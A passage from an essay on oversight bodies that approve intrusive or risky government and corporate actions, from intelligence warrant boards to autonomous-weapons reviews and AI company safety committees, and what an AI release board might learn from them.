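| Swedish Defence Intelligence Court | One judge and two special members | Whether a milder method would do and the intelligence is clearly worth the intrusion | Binding; no appeal |

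### One request through the Dutch tests

Suppose a Dutch intelligence service believes that a foreign hacking group rents servers from a small hosting company. The service wants to hack the company, which has done nothing wrong and doesn't know who its customer is. The minister consents, and the request goes to the TIB.

The members first consider whether the request is necessary. The service has to explain which threat it is investigating and why it needs this power to do so. If it can't, the TIB treats the request as also failing the tests of proportionality, targeting and milder means, since nothing would justify the harm.

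Requests fail most often on proportionality, which was an issue in more than half of the TIB's refusals in 2025, including its refusal of the hacking request that left out known technical risks. The hosting company would be a "non-target", a person or business that the service doesn't regard as a threat but that may hold information about someone who is. The TIB sometimes allows operations against non-targets, but it requires a stronger justification and thinks the services want to use such operations far too widely. Here it would have to consider the company's other customers, whose data is on the same machines, and the risk that the hack breaks something.

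A request that passes this test at first can fail it at renewal, because the board then has new evidence about what the operation has produced. The TIB has written that the services' tapping of internet cables has so far yielded too little relevant information for the amount of data collected, and that it considers this when the services ask to continue.

The service must then show that it couldn't achieve the same thing with a milder power, such as tapping the hacking group's own connection, or through an operation it already runs. It must also target as narrowly as it can, for example by choosing the servers the group rents instead of the company's whole network. Services often get a refused request approved by narrowing it in this way.

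The last test, formal completeness, is the easiest to pass, but some requests still fail it. If a service has used the same power within the past year, the request must describe what that use produced. Some requests in 2025 left this out, and some omitted an entire legal criterion. The TIB says this is partly because the civilian service, the AIVD, had cut back its own legal checks. Even a careful board depends on the applicant to check its requests first.

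A board that examines requests this closely can still get the facts wrong. In 2025 the defence minister appealed against one of the TIB's refusals under the temporary law. The Council of State annulled the refusal because the TIB had misunderstood how far the minister's consent extended and how the service would reduce the data it collected, and told the TIB to decide again. The TIB now writes out every element of a refusal under that law, including the uncontroversial ones, which has delayed some operations. The extra work and delays seem justified to correct a mistake of fact, but the work takes hours that a small board could have spent on other files.

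### How far a judge should defer

A British commissioner who received the hosting company request would start from the minister's conclusions. Under *Part 2 Lawful interception of communications* of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the commissioner reviews whether the minister was right to find an interception warrant necessary and its methods proportionate. The commissioner must apply the principles a court would use on judicial review, in which British judges check whether a public decision is lawful. *Part 5 Equipment interference*, which covers hacking, sets the same test.

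The argument is over what those principles allow. In the traditional version, named after the 1947 *Wednesbury* case, a court overturns a decision as unreasonable only if no reasonable authority could have made it. Under that test, two ministers could reach opposite conclusions about the hosting company, and a judge would have to let both stand. Critics of the double lock feared that the minister would still make the real decision and the judge would only sign it off.

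IPCO answered them in an advisory notice in 2018. Computer Weekly reported that IPCO had rejected the *Wednesbury* test and that commissioners would decide for themselves whether a warrant was necessary, proportionate and lawful. They would consider whether the aim was important enough to limit a fundamental right, whether the method was rationally connected to that aim, whether something less intrusive would do, and whether the result struck a fair balance. David Anderson, who later wrote the 2023 review of the Act, said IPCO had "planted a flag on the government's lawn". Graham Smith, an internet lawyer, expected much closer scrutiny than under *Wednesbury*.

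A British commissioner does much the same work as the TIB on those questions, with two differences. IPCO (2018) published the notice as a guide that doesn't bind the commissioners, so one of them could lawfully be more deferential. Under the notice, ministers also have "a very wide margin of judgment" on whether a warrant serves national security or foreign policy.

There is a reasonable case for giving ministers that margin, because they answer to Parliament, see intelligence from many sources and have to choose between threats, which a judge reading one file can't do. But a judge who must accept that an operation is vital will find almost any intrusion proportionate. The margin is therefore widest in cases where an AI board would have the most to do, such as a cyber operation against a foreign state.

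Deference is harder to justify when the applicant is a company. Its executives may understand their model better than any judge, which is a reason to listen to them, but they don't answer to voters and they profit from approval. If an AI board used the British test for company releases, it would defer to executives without a minister's decision to justify doing so. The test fits military and intelligence uses better, where a minister does decide first, provided that commissioners read it as the 2018 notice does.

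### What each kind of member adds and costs

Judges know how to apply a rule to a file, give reasons and rule against powerful people, but most of them learned to do this in cases with two opposing sides. *Mot ett funktionellt domstolsbegrepp*, a 2016 Swedish law article by the doctoral researchers Otter Johansen and Wejedal, argues that Sweden's intelligence court shouldn't be called a court because it grants permits, which is administrative work, rather than settling disputes. The article describes how Swedish reformers moved the administrative courts towards two-sided hearings so that the parties would gather the facts and the judge could stay neutral. One official inquiry questioned whether a procedure with only one party counts as judging.

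A judge on an approval board usually hears only from the applicant. She can investigate independently, which takes time and technical knowledge, or trust the applicant's account. Sweden's court reduces this problem by also hearing from a lawyer who represents the privacy interests of the general public.

Specialisation also has a drawback. Otter Johansen and Wejedal recount an old Swedish objection to specialised courts, that a judge who sees only one kind of case loses touch with the rest of the law and may drift towards values that other judges would find odd. SIN (2009), a Swedish oversight body, pointed out that the draft law gave the intelligence court only one permanent judge and made the FRA the applicant in every case. A judge who deals with one agency for years may come to see its habits as normal. The American judges return to ordinary trials between applications, which gives them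 some protection against this but leaves them less time to learn the technology.

Lawyers may miss risks that an engineer would see, such as a hack spreading beyond its target, and may not realise that test results are a poor guide to how a model will behave with different tools. There is still a reasonable argument for keeping engineers off the panel. Swedish law reformers have preferred expert witnesses to expert members, because the parties can challenge a witness but can't see what a member tells the other judges in private. This objection loses some of its force in a secret hearing, where only the applicant could challenge the expert. It still matters, because on a panel of two lawyers and an engineer, the lawyers may be unable to tell when the engineer is mistaken.

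The more common danger is that the lawyers outvote her. Suppose a three-member board decides by majority. The technical member spots 60 per cent of the requests that hide a serious technical fault, each lawyer spots 10 per cent, and they judge independently. If they vote without talking, the board refuses a faulty request only when at least two of them see the fault:

0.6 × (1 − 0.9²) + 0.4 × 0.1² ≈ 0.12

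The board would catch 12 per cent of these requests, far fewer than its technical member would catch alone. If she could persuade at least one lawyer in four out of five cases where she sees a fault, the figure would rise to about 48 per cent. Most of her value therefore comes from explaining the problem to people without her training, and a rushed board gives her little chance to do so. Giving her a veto would raise the figure to about 60 per cent, but her mistaken objections would then block sound requests. A milder rule would let any member suspend a decision until the applicant answered a technical question.

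Direct evidence on panels like this is scarce. The TIB's annual report doesn't include votes, so outsiders can't tell how often its lawyers and its technical member disagree. The nearest research concerns American appeals courts, where three judges hear each case. Cross and Tiller found in *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine* (1998) that when legal doctrine conflicted with the majority's political leanings, panels were more likely to follow it if one judge came from the other party. Boyd, Epstein and Martin found in *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging* (2010) that male judges ruled for the plaintiff more often in sex discrimination cases when a woman sat on the panel.

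In both studies a lone judge changed what the majority did, so a lone engineer might also influence a board. But those judges shared their colleagues' legal training and could embarrass them by publishing a dissent. An engineer on a secret board has neither advantage, so she probably has less influence than these results suggest.

Former officials know how an organisation works and which awkward facts its files tend to omit. Having them on a board may also make applicants more willing to accept a refusal. Supporters of Sweden's specialised courts similarly argued that including members from the interested sides increased the parties' trust. But former insiders can keep old loyalties. A former intelligence officer may share the service's idea of an acceptable risk, and an engineer who has left an AI company may hope to return. None of the six boards reserves a seat for people who once worked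 for the services it reviews.

Members of parliament have a mandate from voters, which judges and engineers lack. That matters most when the board has to decide how much risk the public should bear. But members of parliament also have party loyalties, and they have little time to read files, which may be why France lets a judge handle the routine ones.

### The European minimum

European human rights law sets a minimum standard for boards that approve bulk interception, in which a state collects communications in large quantities and then searches them. The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided two cases on the subject on 25 May 2021. In one of them, *Big Brother Watch and Others v. The United Kingdom*, it required independent authorisation at the outset, when the state defines the operation's aim and scope. It also required supervision during the operation and an independent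 review afterwards.

The authorising body must be independent of the executive, but it doesn't have to be a court. The judges called judicial authorisation an "important safeguard against arbitrariness" but not a "necessary requirement". They cared more about what the body knows. It must know the purpose of the interception and which cables or other routes the state is likely to tap, so that it can judge whether the operation is necessary and proportionate. The authorisation must also identify at least the types of search terms analysts will use, though the judges accepted that listing every term might be impractical.

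Britain's earlier system, which the double lock has since replaced, failed this standard because a minister alone issued the warrants. Several officials inside the agency reviewed each application first, which the judges thought valuable but not a substitute for independent approval. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's 24-hour check of Claude Mythos Preview would not count as independent authorisation, however expert the staff who ran it. This is only an analogy, because the European Convention binds states and not companies.

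Sweden also lost, by 15 votes to 2, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Insufficient safeguards in bulk signals-intelligence gathering risked arbitrariness and abuse* (2021). The main failings came after the approval stage. Sweden had no clear rule on destroying intercepted material that contained no personal data, and no duty to consider privacy before passing material to foreign partners. The later review of complaints was also weak, partly because the inspectorate had two roles and gave no reasoned decisions. An article in Verfassungsblog (2021) observed that Sweden's safeguards, including approval by the intelligence court, had almost entirely persuaded the Grand Chamber.

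EFF, an American digital rights group, objected that the Grand Chamber should have ended bulk interception instead of regulating it. It quoted Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, who wrote that the judgment had "opened the gates for an electronic 'Big Brother' in Europe". A board that approves mass surveillance by AI case by case creates the same risk, because the government can point to the board whenever somebody proposes a ban. A legislature should therefore decide which uses to prohibit before it asks a board to judge the rest.

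### A test for AI where no statute defines acceptable risk

The surveillance boards apply tests that a legislature wrote. An AI board might have to decide whether to approve a model's release even though no law limits how much the model may help a hacker, for example. It would need a test that doesn't require its members to invent an acceptable level of risk.

The quickest solution is to hold the company to its own published safety policy, because the members would only have to check whether the company had done what it promised. But the company wrote the policy and can loosen it before the next release.

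The board could instead compare the model with what is already available. Officials seem to have left this point unsettled in the Fable 5 case, where Anthropic argued that weaker models could do the same things. Such a comparison is easier to test than an absolute level of danger, but it allows the accepted risk to rise steadily over several releases. If each of ten models may be 10 per cent riskier than the one before, the last will be about 2.6 times as risky as the starting point (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6), even though no single approval looked reckless. Fixing the baseline at a particular date would prevent this, but the company would then complain, sometimes correctly, that a refusal protects nobody because a rival already sells something just as dangerous.

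A better test would adapt the Dutch question about milder means. The applicant would describe its plan and the next safer way of carrying it out. For a model release, the options might be publishing the weights or offering the model through the company's own servers. For a cyber operation, they might be letting an AI system choose its own route through a network or confining it to machines that a human has listed. The board would approve the riskier option only if its extra benefit clearly outweighed its extra harm. The word "clearly" is taken from Swedish law, and it would mean that the board chooses the safer option in doubtful cases.

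The members would first check that the file is complete, because this is easy to do and later estimates would be unreliable if the file left out known failures. They would then have to estimate only the difference in harm between two concrete plans, which is a smaller task than deciding how dangerous a model may be. If they couldn't estimate that difference, they could approve whichever plan the applicant could reverse.

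When the applicant is a government, the board could follow the American court's example. It would make its own findings on the facts, such as how reliably the AI system stays within its limits, but largely accept the elected government's view of whether the target matters. A company's claims about the benefits of its product would not deserve this deference.

The board can't decide by comparing options when even the safest one might be too dangerous. Neither judges nor engineers have special authority to set the limit on acceptable danger. If the legislature hasn't set one, the board could require the applicant to show that it can detect serious harm and stop the system in time, and refuse approval if it can't. Some applicants with safe models would fail that test, and they would have good reason to press the legislature for a clearer rule.

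## Panels of serving officials and company insiders

The judges on surveillance boards come from outside the services they review, while the officials who approve the Pentagon's autonomous weapons all work for the Pentagon. AI companies' safety bodies fall between the two. They consist largely of outsiders, but those outsiders often sit on the company's own board or have only the powers the company gave them.

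### The Pentagon's two approvals

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human involvement. The U.S. Department of Defense has had a directive on such weapons since 2012. The current version is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023).

Unless an exemption applies, a new autonomous weapon needs approval from three officials before formal development begins and again before it goes into operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Any one of the three can stop a weapon by refusing approval.

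At the first approval, the officials review the weapon's design and plans to check that commanders will be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended; otherwise, it must break off or request human input. The design must keep failures unlikely and account for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. The officials also need a test plan, a plan for following the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, and a preliminary legal review.

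The second approval depends on results. Testers must have tried the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who interferes with it, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. Operators need proper training and controls they can understand. Somebody must monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings or data that could make it fail, and lawyers must have finished their review.

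An AI board could copy this sequence. A company that has already paid to train a model will press much harder for approval than one that is still planning, so an early hearing lets the board object while changes still cost little.

The criteria leave the officials a lot of discretion. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) quotes a US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term and says no fixed level of human judgement suits every weapon. The officials only have to make sure that the weapon can do its job with an "acceptable" risk of unintended attacks. They decide for themselves, in private, what is acceptable. An AI release board without a statute would also have to set its own standard.

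Many systems don't need the three officials' approval. The exemptions cover weapons that attack only targets a human has selected, and several kinds of human-supervised defence for bases, ships and vehicles. The Pentagon has to document why a weapon is exempt, but the three officials don't have to confirm the exemption. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, so an AI system that hacked into an enemy's power grid on its own wouldn't need their approval.

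Software that only recommends targets is outside the review too, because a person still makes the choice. Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Even without that change, the officials' workload may grow. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine to envisage systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, according to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A weapon that worked this way would usually meet the directive's definition of autonomous.

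### The urgent waiver and the missing record

The deputy secretary of defense can waive both approvals in cases of "urgent military need". Any official who signs them can ask for the waiver, so a reviewer who expects a colleague to object can try to avoid the review altogether. The waiver does not remove the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality.

A Dutch minister who uses the urgent route still faces review by the TIB afterwards. The Pentagon's waiver has no such later review, and the directive sets no end date for it. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the waiver a significant loophole. Congress has since required the secretary of defense to tell the defence committees about each waiver within 30 days, with the reason and the expected duration (*Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*). The committees can object, but the law doesn't let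 them cancel the waiver.

The Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement of the policy on the department's own use of AI, even its list of prohibited uses, if the exception is lawful, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*.

The public doesn't know how many weapons Pentagon officials have approved, refused or given a waiver. In March 2019, more than six years after the policy began, a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the review. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or those that did had received waivers. In August 2023 an official said the process had started, but the Pentagon refused to discuss any particular weapon (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Congress now requires a yearly report on approvals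 and deployments until 2029, so its defence committees may know more.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite its autonomous weapons directive and ordered a review of it every year to keep up with AI. Senator Ruben Gallego asked whether 90 days was enough time to study the risk of friendly fire and civilian deaths, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human "has always been in the loop", but the 2023 text allows weapons that choose their own targets once the officials have approved the weapons.

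The deadline passed in early September, and by early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version. It must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change, but it doesn't have to tell the public.

The Senate Armed Services Committee has approved a bill that would write the review into law, making it harder for a future secretary to drop. The bill would also have the Pentagon's operational test office check that these weapons work as expected, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. Jack Reed, who co-wrote the text that the Senate committee largely adopted, is in line to chair the committee from January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

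### Keeping or disclosing a software flaw

When an American agency finds an unknown flaw in popular software, it can use the flaw to break into foreign computers or tell the software's maker, who will then fix it for everyone, including the foreign target. Agencies choose between the two through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The White House published the current charter for this process in November 2017.

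Ten departments and agencies sit on the Equities Review Board. They include the CIA and the Defense Department, which want flaws they can exploit, and the Commerce and Homeland Security departments, which have more reason to want them fixed. The NSA runs the board's secretariat.

The agency that found the flaw submits it with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. The secretariat informs the other agencies within one business day, and they then have five business days to claim an interest and to agree or object. If any agency objects, specialists from the agencies involved have seven business days to find a compromise. If they fail, the matter goes to the board, which meets monthly, or sooner if necessary. The board votes if it can't reach consensus. An agency that loses can contest the result through the National Security Council, where more senior officials settle it. If the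 government keeps a flaw secret, the board reviews that decision each year.

Every member is an insider, but some have a duty to argue the other side. The Pentagon's three signatories do different jobs but answer to the same boss, whereas a Commerce official who objects to the NSA's plan is doing what her own department wants. The NSA's representatives may still have more influence, because they usually know more about the flaw and what it could be used for.

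Few figures have been published. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review. The makers had already fixed some of the rest, and the agency had kept the others. The government's first annual figure, which the journalist Kim Zetter reported in 2025, was 39 disclosures in 2023. Ten of those flaws had gone through the process in an earlier year, so the government had presumably kept them at first.

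Neither figure shows how strict the process is. If the other 29 disclosures in 2023 were 91 per cent of that year's new cases, the government kept about three new flaws secret, but if they were half, it kept 29. In the NSA's percentage, a trivial flaw also counts the same as one that opens millions of computers to attack, and a flaw counts as a success even if the agency used it for years before disclosing it.

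The best-known case is EternalBlue, an NSA tool built on a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years. The NSA warned Microsoft only after somebody had stolen the tool, and Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017. Two months later criminals used the same flaw to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted British hospitals and many other organizations. The public still doesn't know whether the board considered this flaw.

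Some flaws never reach the board. The charter allows exceptions where the government has an agreement with a foreign partner or a private company. In 2016 the FBI paid a contractor to unlock an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. The FBI said it hadn't bought the technical details of the method, so it had nothing to submit. An agency can thus avoid review by arranging not to learn the details of a flaw. An AI company could similarly avoid review by not running a test whose result would oblige it to ask for approval.

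Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, two former White House cyber officials, recommended in *Government's Role in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2016) that Homeland Security take over the secretariat from the NSA. The 2017 charter kept it at the NSA. The secretariat circulates the files and keeps the records, so it has some influence over what the other agencies see, even when its own agency is outvoted.

Defenders of keeping software flaws secret argue that other people seldom find the same ones. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied more than 200 flaws and estimated that outsiders rediscovered about 6 per cent of them in a year. AI models now search code for flaws far faster than people could in 2017, so the rate is probably much higher today. A board that relied on the old estimate would keep flaws secret for too long, and its yearly reviews may be too infrequent.

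Britain's version sits inside GCHQ, its electronic spying agency. As GCHQ described the process in 2018, a technical panel looks at each flaw first, and an equities board takes the cases that the panel can't settle. The board's chair usually comes from the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that protects British networks. The centre's chief executive handles the hardest cases, and can pass an exceptional one to the director of GCHQ and then to the foreign secretary. GCHQ starts by assuming that it will disclose a flaw, and at least once a year it reviews any decision to keep one secret.

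Having a defender as chair gives the defenders more influence than they have in a process run by the NSA. But the chair and the hackers belong to the same organisation, and the trade and finance ministries lack the permanent seats that their American counterparts have.

IPCO, the judge-led office behind the double lock, oversees the process. It checks how GCHQ makes such decisions but doesn't approve each one the way it approves surveillance warrants. It took on this task without extra money. Even so, having someone outside GCHQ who can look at how insiders reached a decision is considerably better than asking the insiders to judge themselves.

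### Safety committees and trusts at AI companies

| Body | Who sits on it | Can it stop a release? | Has it done so? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Directors of OpenAI's nonprofit parent | Yes | Not public |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees with no financial stake in the company | Not directly; it appoints most of the directors | No known case |
| Committees under the White House accord | Independent directors of each company | Not specified | No known case |
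| Meta's Oversight Board | Outside lawyers, journalists and former officials | No; it can reverse decisions about individual posts | No |

OpenAI's committee has the clearest power. Under the terms of the company's October 2025 restructuring, agreed with Delaware's attorney general, it can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. When the board set up the committee in May 2024, its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose launches it would review. Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members included Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the NSA until that year.

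Kolter told the Associated Press soon afterwards that the committee could ask for delays until the company had put protections in place. He declined to say whether it had ever done so. Just Security points out that the committee's decisions are not public, and that it did not stop OpenAI from adding mental health features to ChatGPT despite calls for caution. The committee may have examined the features and found them acceptable, so this criticism doesn't show that it failed, but outsiders have no way to tell.

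The members have another possible conflict of interest. They don't work for OpenAI, but they sit on the board of the nonprofit, which owned about a quarter of the company after the restructuring. The nonprofit can give away more money if the company does well, so even members with purely charitable motives have a reason to want a release to go ahead.

OpenAI and Microsoft have also shared a review body that had to approve certain releases. In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. A former OpenAI employee told the New York Times in 2024 that the test had used an early form of GPT-4 without the body's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then acknowledged running a small test before the body had reviewed it.

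The trustees of Anthropic's trust choose directors, and their appointees now hold a majority of the board. The trust could therefore stop a release only by persuading the directors or, over time, replacing them. That may influence the company's general direction, but it is much too slow for an urgent decision. Members of Meta's Oversight Board objected in Tech Policy Press that Anthropic has not published the trust's governing agreement, that trustees serve one-year terms, and that shareholders can override them using poorly understood powers. Anthropic did delay Mythos Preview and its next frontier model, but neither decision is known to have come from the trustees.

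On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord that asks every company to have a committee. National Law Review describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, and an outside auditor checks it again. A committee of independent directors receives the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

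The accord doesn't specify what the committee must do about a serious problem, so a company could comply even if its committee never delays anything. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, and nobody has to publish the audit. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Its best feature is that the reports go to directors who don't run the company. In many companies, a bad test result would otherwise go no further than the executive who wanted the launch.

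### Meta's outside panel

Since 2020, an Oversight Board of outsiders has reviewed Meta's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram. It applies Meta's own rules and human rights principles in written rulings. Meta funds the board through a trust so that managers can't cut off the money after a ruling they dislike. The company has promised to obey rulings on individual posts, but the board's wider recommendations are only advice.

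The board's most famous case concerned Trump's accounts, which Facebook suspended indefinitely after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. The board agreed that his posts had supported the attackers, but ruled that an indefinite suspension had no basis in any standard. It gave Facebook six months to settle its policies and decide again, according to Tech Policy Press, and Facebook then fixed the suspension at two years. The board had required Facebook to act under a rule, but left the company to write it. An AI board could do the same with a company whose safety policy didn't cover the risk at hand.

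In January 2025, Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hate speech. Its Oversight Board later criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily, but had no power to delay them. The board can rule on large parts of Meta's policy when a single post raises them, but Meta makes the broader decisions about the platform.

Suzanne Nossel, a member of the board, has also argued for outside oversight of AI companies. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, she discusses the document in which Anthropic sets out how its model Claude should behave. She finds it both heartening and deeply alarming, and the Tech Policy Press article, citing her, adds that nothing in the document enforces it. Nossel and her colleagues have an interest in recommending the kind of body they sit on. Their board is still good evidence that a company can publicly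 bind itself to outsiders' decisions and obey them for years, as long as each decision requires only a small sacrifice, and delaying a frontier model would be a much larger sacrifice than restoring a post.

### Are insiders better judges?

Insiders know more, and a large study of research grants suggests that this can outweigh their bias. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Danielle Li examined almost 100,000 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. She compared applications whose review committees had similar numbers of members working in the applicant's area, but different numbers of permanent members among them. Permanent members have more influence than temporary ones. Each additional permanent member in the applicant's area raised the chance of funding by about 2 per cent, whatever the quality of the work. These members were also better at telling good applications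 from bad ones, and the benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias.

The grant reviewers liked a field of research, but they didn't work for the applicant. Closer ties seem to bias reviewers more. Genevieve Pham-Kanter, in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), studied 15,739 votes by 1,379 members of committees that advise the American drug regulator. Compared with members who had no financial ties, those with ties only to the drug's maker had about 1.5 times the odds of voting for the drug, and those who had served on an advisory board only for the maker had about five times the odds. Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors showed no such bias.

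If a member without ties votes for a drug 60 per cent of the time, these odds imply about 69 per cent for a member with a tie only to the drug's maker and 88 per cent for one who advised only that company. Some of the difference may arise because companies invite experts who already like their products. A board that wants honest votes can keep those people off the panel without knowing whether their ties caused the difference.

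Bias in individual votes doesn't always change a result. In *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns* (2006), Peter Lurie and colleagues looked at 221 meetings of the same regulator's committees. Excluding members with conflicts would have made most votes less favourable to the drug but would not have reversed any majority. Those committees were large, though, while one biased member of a three-person panel, like the Pentagon's or the TIB, has a third of the votes.

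Knowledge and independence multiply. If *s* is the chance that a reviewer spots the fault in a bad request, and *w* is the chance that she objects once she has spotted it, then she catches a share

*d* = *s* × *w*

A company's own staff can be the best-informed reviewers and still make a weak board if they don't object to the faults they find. In a hypothetical case, an insider who spots 60 per cent of the faults but objects to only half of those raises 30 per cent of the total, less than an outsider who spots 35 per cent and objects to them all.

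The other arguments for insiders are weaker than the argument from knowledge. Outsiders can get security clearance, as the judges on surveillance boards do. Insiders are also not always quick. A disputed software flaw can take 13 business days to reach the Equities Review Board and then has to wait for a meeting, while the TIB decides nearly all its requests within a week. Trust is a better argument, since engineers may tell a colleague about doubts they would leave out of a file for a regulator. But the colleague may feel unable to act on what was said in confidence.

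Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 directive, told NOTUS that he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. He is probably right about failures that endanger the military's own troops. A commander has less reason to worry about an error that harms foreign civilians, or about a weapon that works as intended but is used unlawfully. Similarly, an AI company will usually find and fix faults that annoy its customers, but it has less reason to worry about a model that helps somebody attack a hospital, because the harm falls mostly on others.

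Career incentives can also lower an official's *w* without anybody asking her to approve a bad request. In October 2026 the Pentagon told officials who approve anti-drone systems to treat delay as an operational risk. An official who refuses a request must send a written explanation to the military's counter-drone task force, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which reprints the announcement. If she hasn't decided within 30 days, the applicant reports this to the defense secretary's office. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the task force "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy".

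Drones that threaten bases are a real emergency, and requiring written reasons is a good rule, but the announcement requires them only for refusals. This gives a tired official a reason to approve doubtful requests. An AI board could remove that incentive by requiring equally full reasons for approvals. It could also let insiders brief the members and answer their questions, but give the votes to people whose careers don't depend on the applicant, and assign one insider from a rival department or a security team to argue for refusal.

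## What the board is told

An outside board member who is willing to refuse a bad request may still approve one because the fault can't be seen in the applicant's file.

A judge reviewing a request for a secret wiretap hears only from the applicant. The target can't point out what the file leaves out, as the other side would in an ordinary trial. Police wiretaps and search warrants begin the same way, but a defendant can often challenge them later in court. Targets of American intelligence wiretaps have generally had no such chance, according to *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021), a report by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General.

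A duty of candour is meant to make up for the absence of an opposing party. The applicant must tell the judge everything that matters, including facts that hurt its own case. Applications to the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court must contain all material facts, and FBI policy requires every statement in them to be "scrupulously accurate".

The FBI checks the facts in its applications to the court through its Woods Procedures, which it adopted in 2001 after the court complained about errors in 75 applications. The agent in charge of the case collects a document to support each factual statement, and a supervisor compares the documents with the application and signs a form. When a statement comes from an informant, though, the agent only has to show that the informant said it, not that it is true.

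### The Carter Page applications

Carter Page advised Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, which the FBI was investigating for possible coordination with Russia. Agents wanted to wiretap him in August 2016, but government lawyers thought the evidence was too weak. On 19 September the agents received a set of reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer, and went back to the lawyers the same day. The court approved the wiretap in October and renewed it three times, with a different judge handling each of the four applications. The surveillance lasted about 11 months.

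The FBI told the court that Page was acting as an agent of Russia. In its first application, the FBI described Russia's interference in the election, a foreign government's tip that Russia had offered to help the campaign, and Page's past contacts with Russian intelligence officers. It also reported his remark to an FBI informant that Russians had given him an "open checkbook" to fund a think tank.

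The application relied entirely on Steele for the claim that Page himself had worked with Moscow on the election. Steele's reports alleged that Page had secretly met two powerful Russians in July 2016 and had been a go-between for the campaign manager, Paul Manafort, in a "well-developed conspiracy". The FBI vouched for Steele by stating that his earlier reporting had been "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings". It did tell the court that Page denied the allegations, and it speculated in a footnote that the person who hired Steele wanted to discredit Trump.

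The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) found seven significant errors and omissions in that first application. The FBI left out that Page had been an approved "operational contact" of another US agency from 2008 to 2013. He had told that agency about his dealings with one of the Russian officers, and an agency employee had judged him candid. In the application, the FBI used his contacts with the same officer as evidence against him.

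The description of Steele was wrong too. Only some of his earlier reporting had been corroborated, and none of it had been used in a criminal case. The agents hadn't cleared the description with Steele's FBI handler, as the Woods Procedures required. They also didn't tell the court that Steele had called one of his main sources a "boaster". They said that Steele had shared his election research only with his client and the FBI, although a document in their own file contradicted this.

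The FBI also had secret recordings that helped Page. He told an informant that he had "literally never met" Manafort, and later denied meeting the two Russians. George Papadopoulos, another campaign adviser, denied on tape that anyone in the campaign was working with Russia to release stolen emails. The application quoted the parts of Page's conversations that supported the FBI's theory and omitted these denials.

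The three renewals repeated all seven faults and added ten more. Before the later renewals, the FBI interviewed the person who had collected much of Steele's information, and that person's account contradicted important parts of Steele's reports. Those renewals said only that the FBI had met this person and found them "truthful and cooperative", which a judge would naturally have taken as confirmation of the reports.

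The worst single act came in June 2017, when an FBI lawyer altered an email. The agent who had to swear to the last renewal wanted a definite answer about whether Page had had a relationship with the other agency. A liaison officer there wrote to the lawyer that, as far as the officer recalled, Page had. The lawyer inserted "not a source" into the email before forwarding it, and the agent signed. The lawyer later pleaded guilty to making a false statement.

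Apart from that email, the inspector general found no evidence in documents or testimony that the agents had meant to mislead anyone, or that political bias had led the FBI to seek the wiretap. But the agents could not explain the errors satisfactorily. Some didn't remember why they had left a fact out, and others had thought it unimportant. That second explanation points to the basic weakness of a duty of candour, which is that the person who decides which facts matter usually already believes in the case.

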